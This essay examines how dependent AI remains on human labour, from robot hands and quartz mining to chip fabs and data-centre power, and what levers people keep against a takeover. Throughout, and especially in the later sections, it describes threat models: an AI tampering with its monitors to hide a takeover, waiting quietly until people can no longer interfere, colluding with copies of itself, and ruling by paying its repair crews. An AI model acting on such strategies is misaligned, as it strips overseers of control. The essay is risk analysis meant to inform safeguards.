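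### Ten years or fifty?

In 2026 Asterisk published a conversation between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics. Cotra thought self-sufficient AI was more likely than not within ten years. Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, and his median estimate was fifty years. He saw a 10–20% chance that it would never happen.

Lee doubts that today's robots have good enough bodies, especially hands. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can pick up something fragile without crushing it. Cotra, like Shulman, suspects that software is the bigger problem, as it was for self-driving cars, but she isn't sure. She wants to know whether $100 million would buy a great robot hand or whether nobody knows how to make one.

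Lee conceded that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs, though people might first have to redesign the world's machines with bigger knobs. Denain and Rivière note that warehouse work doesn't require full dexterity, and that good software has often made up for simple grippers. But each hand of Tesla's current humanoid has about 50 actuators, the devices that move its joints. If most makers copied that design, each robot might need three times as many precision gears, which are already scarce.

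Durability may be a bigger problem. With food and rest, a human body can work for decades, and a cut finger heals. Lee imagines a prototype robot that runs for an hour or two on its battery and needs repairs after a few days. Six years before the conversation, he watched Starship's delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus. They worked well, and he expected to see them everywhere soon. Starship has grown a lot, but its robots still aren't everywhere, and Lee suspects that maintenance and thin profits are part of the reason. Even prototypes that work well can be slow to spread, but companies would try harder to solve these problems in a chip factory, because making AI chips is much more profitable than delivering lunches.

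Lee also guessed that mass production would come 10 to 20 years after a good prototype. Cotra asked whether they could extrapolate if production were doubling every year, and Lee agreed that growth becomes predictable once it has started, provided the robots don't keep breaking. Starting from the latest pace of about 64,000 humanoids a year, annual doubling would bring total production to 100 million in the eleventh year and a billion in the fourteenth. Both dates fall within Lee's range, so he and Cotra could largely agree on how fast factories can multiply. They disagree about when that growth starts, because Cotra thinks today's robots may already be nearly good enough, while Lee is still waiting for a good prototype.

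An AI would also need people for odd jobs spread around the world, such as climbing telephone poles to replace cables and wriggling through crawl spaces to connect them. Even if a robot could do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, someone would have to be there to do the rest. Hanson's autarky objection therefore applies to repairs too. Cotra suggested that a few thousand people might be enough to support millions of robots, but Lee disagreed and thought it could take millions of people or far more.

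Cotra replies that general-purpose robots could learn these jobs together, just as language models learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions around the same time. This is a good reason to think the number of people an AI needs could fall suddenly. But language models learned from text that people had already written, and hardly anyone has recorded the hand movements of line repairers.

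Cotra also thinks an AI might skip robots and develop tiny self-replicating machines based on biology. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it might take decades.

### From quartz to a working chip

Making an AI chip requires extremely pure quartz. Two companies in Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina, produce about 95% of the world's supply, according to Semiconductor Digest. TechSpot's *Two mines in North Carolina* describes how workers there dig out the rock, turn it into gravel and then sand, separate out the other minerals and mill what is left into powder.

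Manufacturers use most of this quartz to make crucibles for melting silicon, rather than in the chips themselves. They melt the silicon at more than 1,400°C. According to the American Ceramic Society, they then lower a seed crystal into the melt and slowly pull it out while turning it, so that the silicon hardens into a cylinder. An impure crucible would contaminate the silicon, and manufacturers can use each crucible only once.

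In September 2024 Hurricane Helene flooded Spruce Pine. Hunterbrook's *WE’VE GOT A LOT OF PEOPLE KILLED HERE* describes a visit to a quartz plant that was deserted because its workers were helping their neighbours. The stoppage did little harm to chipmakers. Tom's Hardware's *Quartz mine crucial for making chips reopens* reports that a mine was working again ten days after the storm, and that most chipmakers and their suppliers had enough silicon in stock to get through a disruption. A longer stoppage would be more serious. TechInsights found that no other source matched Spruce Pine's purity and capacity, and that nobody was making synthetic quartz on a large enough scale.

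Other companies slice the silicon cylinders into wafers and send them to chip factories, known as fabs. The Taiwanese company TSMC runs the most important ones for AI. It depends on the Dutch company ASML for the machines that print the finest circuits. A few Korean and American firms supply the fast memory that goes beside the finished chip. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out that a surplus at one of these stages can't make up for a shortage at another.

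Inside a fab, robots already carry the wafers, and TSMC uses AI to look for defects and predict when machines will need maintenance. But people still have to fix the machines, and TSMC advertises for equipment engineers to maintain the tools on its production line and to diagnose and fix faults. Even a new fab needs a lot of staff. ESMC, a joint venture between TSMC and three European chip companies, expects its Dresden plant to employ about 2,000 people and make 480,000 wafers a year, or about 240 per person.

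The finished chips go into servers, which technicians install in a data centre. According to *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026), a large site draws tens to hundreds of megawatts, and its demand can change quickly enough to cause problems for the grid. The data centre therefore also needs electricians, cooling engineers and power company staff.

Lee asked Asterisk's readers to imagine that everyone in the chip industry vanished, leaving the machines and the textbooks behind. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of workers know things that nobody has written down, such as the exact settings that stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault. Cotra replied that companies will train AIs to do this work because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve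 by trial and error.

Recent hiring supports Lee's view of the present situation. TrendForce's *Tesla Reportedly Ramps TeraFab Hiring in Taiwan* (2026) describes Tesla advertising in Taiwan for engineers with more than ten years' experience to work on a chip plant that may cost $20 billion to $25 billion. Tesla presumably wouldn't need such experienced engineers if a manual could teach what they know. But an AI working beside them for a few years might learn much of it, and their employers would have good reason to allow this. TweakTown's *TSMC has 24 semiconductor fabs under construction worldwide, 83,825 employees in total* reports that TSMC is short of workers and is turning to robots and AI to help it grow.

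### How automated are factories now?

In the 1980s General Motors tried to build a factory with no people in it. The robots couldn't tell one car model from another, and the company eventually closed the plant. The Economist's *Manufacturing's 'ChatGPT moment' has arrived* contrasts this with a Siemens factory in Amberg, Germany, which makes about 20 times as much as it did in 1989 with roughly the same number of workers, but still can't run without them. Automation like Amberg's would help an AI that wanted fast growth much more than one that wanted to do without people.

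Most factory robots are mechanical arms rather than humanoids. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* says that factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025 and will install about 806,000 in 2029. That is growth of about 7% a year from this year's forecast of 655,000. This rate doesn't suggest that the industry expects to replace all its workers soon.

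Humanoid robots are improving, but they do one job at a time. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes a robot that taps holes in seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, compared with about 18 for a worker. Another separates pieces of a single type of fabric with a 97% success rate. The head of the company that makes the fabric robot says that humanoids still can't run a whole production process without people. BMW told the New York Times that the humanoid it is testing in South Carolina is slower than its human workers, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026).

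Eric Drexler, whose ideas about nanotechnology came up in the foom debate, thinks humanoid robots are a distraction. In AI Prospects' *Toward deep automation*, he argues that a simple machine making one movement might cost a hundredth as much as a robot and work ten times as fast, giving a thousand times the output per dollar. AI could design long chains of these machines. Jobs that need human-like hands, such as assembling one-off equipment, are hard to automate but don't come up often. If Drexler is right, production could become enormously cheaper, and growth would come well before self-sufficiency because people would still be doing the awkward jobs.

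Even robot factories would need people at first. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 40,000 construction workers to build the plants, and then 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them.

Cotra's forecasts about software have recently been too cautious. The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* (2026) reports that some of her January predictions about AI capabilities had started to come true by March. This makes it more likely that AI will be clever enough to run a fab within ten years, but it is weaker evidence about when robot joints will last ten years.

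### Which kinds of refusal would work?

Cutting the power is the quickest way to stop an AI, because a data centre can't run once its backup generators are out of fuel. A strike by grid crews would take longer to work, since power lines can go some time without repairs. A strike at the quartz mines might make no difference for months, because companies hold stocks of silicon. Striking miners or chipmakers could stop an AI from growing, but even if every fab closed, it could keep running for years on the chips already in data centres.

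Destroying a fab would have the same limitation and would also deprive everyone else of chips. It might still be worth doing if the alternative were losing control permanently, but a government would need to be very sure of that before bombing Taiwan's most valuable factories.

Other countries could obstruct an AI too. Governments can already restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. China has power over the supply of several raw materials, but BRG's *When the Chips Are Down* says China doesn't control the tools, software or human knowledge needed for advanced chips. An AI that had captured one government would therefore still need the cooperation of several others, or a large stockpile of parts.

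People could also get help from other AIs. In Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, Lee points out that anyone can avoid being humiliated by a chess program if they run a second copy and play the moves it recommends. He thinks the question is whether the best AI could beat humans advised by the second-best, given that governments and companies start with nearly all the resources. This is a good argument if the advisers are honest. OpenAI's agents worked together in the July attack, so asking another copy of the same model may be a mistake. A rival company's AI would be safer, though in *AI 2027* the American and Chinese AIs make a deal with each other.

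### Why people might not use their power

The AI in Shulman's scenario would hide its takeover by tampering with the systems that monitor it, so people wouldn't know to go on strike.

People may also benefit from the AI. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people may be able to stop a system and still face strong pressure to keep it running. Once an AI manages an economy, cutting its power might also stop hospitals, payments and food deliveries. People and the AI would depend on each other, and people might run out of food before the AI ran out of spare parts.

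Acting together is difficult even when people know the danger. Suppose a fab has 2,000 workers and would have to close if 1,500 of them left. Each worker who walks out is certain to lose a month's pay, but is very unlikely to be the one whose absence forces the fab to close. Everyone might therefore want the strike to succeed but prefer to leave it to others. Hyundai's workers did go on strike over robots, Carscoops reports, but the company still took full ownership of the robot maker Boston Dynamics.

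*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a similar problem. In the model, AIs of the same family share software and computers, so one failure can disable them all. People then choose which AIs to restore. Helping people takes resources that an AI could have used to copy itself, but people are more likely to restore an AI that has helped them.

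The insurance stops being worthwhile if people can't tell which AIs helped, or if the AIs get good enough at restoring themselves. It can also fail if AIs that can already grow without help become so numerous that people can give each one too little assistance. People also have a reason to stop checking, since the checker bears the burden and everyone shares the benefit. Lo and Zhao find that AIs unable to restore themselves can't drive humanity to extinction, because they decline along with the people they depend on.

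The model isn't based on data, and its AIs evolve over many generations instead of planning ahead, so it can't predict what a scheming AI would do. But it shows that dependence protects people only while they are willing and able to reward the AIs that serve them.

### An AI that waits

An AI that stayed quiet, as Shulman suggested, wouldn't have to build secret factories, because companies would automate the mines and chip fabs for their own profit. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) describes how this could happen in space, where machines could start with supplies from Earth and make more and more of their own parts. People would gradually lose the ability to interfere with them, without a battle. The same could happen on Earth through ordinary investment.

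Cotra expects a period in which robots do most of the work and nobody is sure how replaceable the remaining people are. An AI that got rid of them too early might discover, when a transformer burned out, that it still needed some of them. A cautious AI would therefore wait until well after it seemed self-sufficient, which would give people more time.

But an AI that waits risks being replaced by its makers first, the danger Shulman described. On Cotra's forecast it would probably have to wait up to ten years, and on Lee's about fifty, while AI companies replace their leading models every few months. The original AI would gain nothing by waiting unless it could pass its goals on to its successors, and each new model would give its makers another chance to notice what it was doing.

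But an AI might not need to be self-sufficient before taking control. Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control of it while people still did essential physical work. Dependence is therefore better protection against extinction than against a takeover, because an AI that killed its repair crews would soon stop working, but it could stay in power for a long time by paying them well.

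Cotra wants someone to map the whole process of making and running AI, count the people it still needs, and track that number over time. The count would be difficult, but power stations, mines and chip factories are easier to inspect than an AI's intentions. If the number fell from tens of millions to a hundred thousand during an economic boom, people would have lost most of their leverage, even if every AI still followed instructions.
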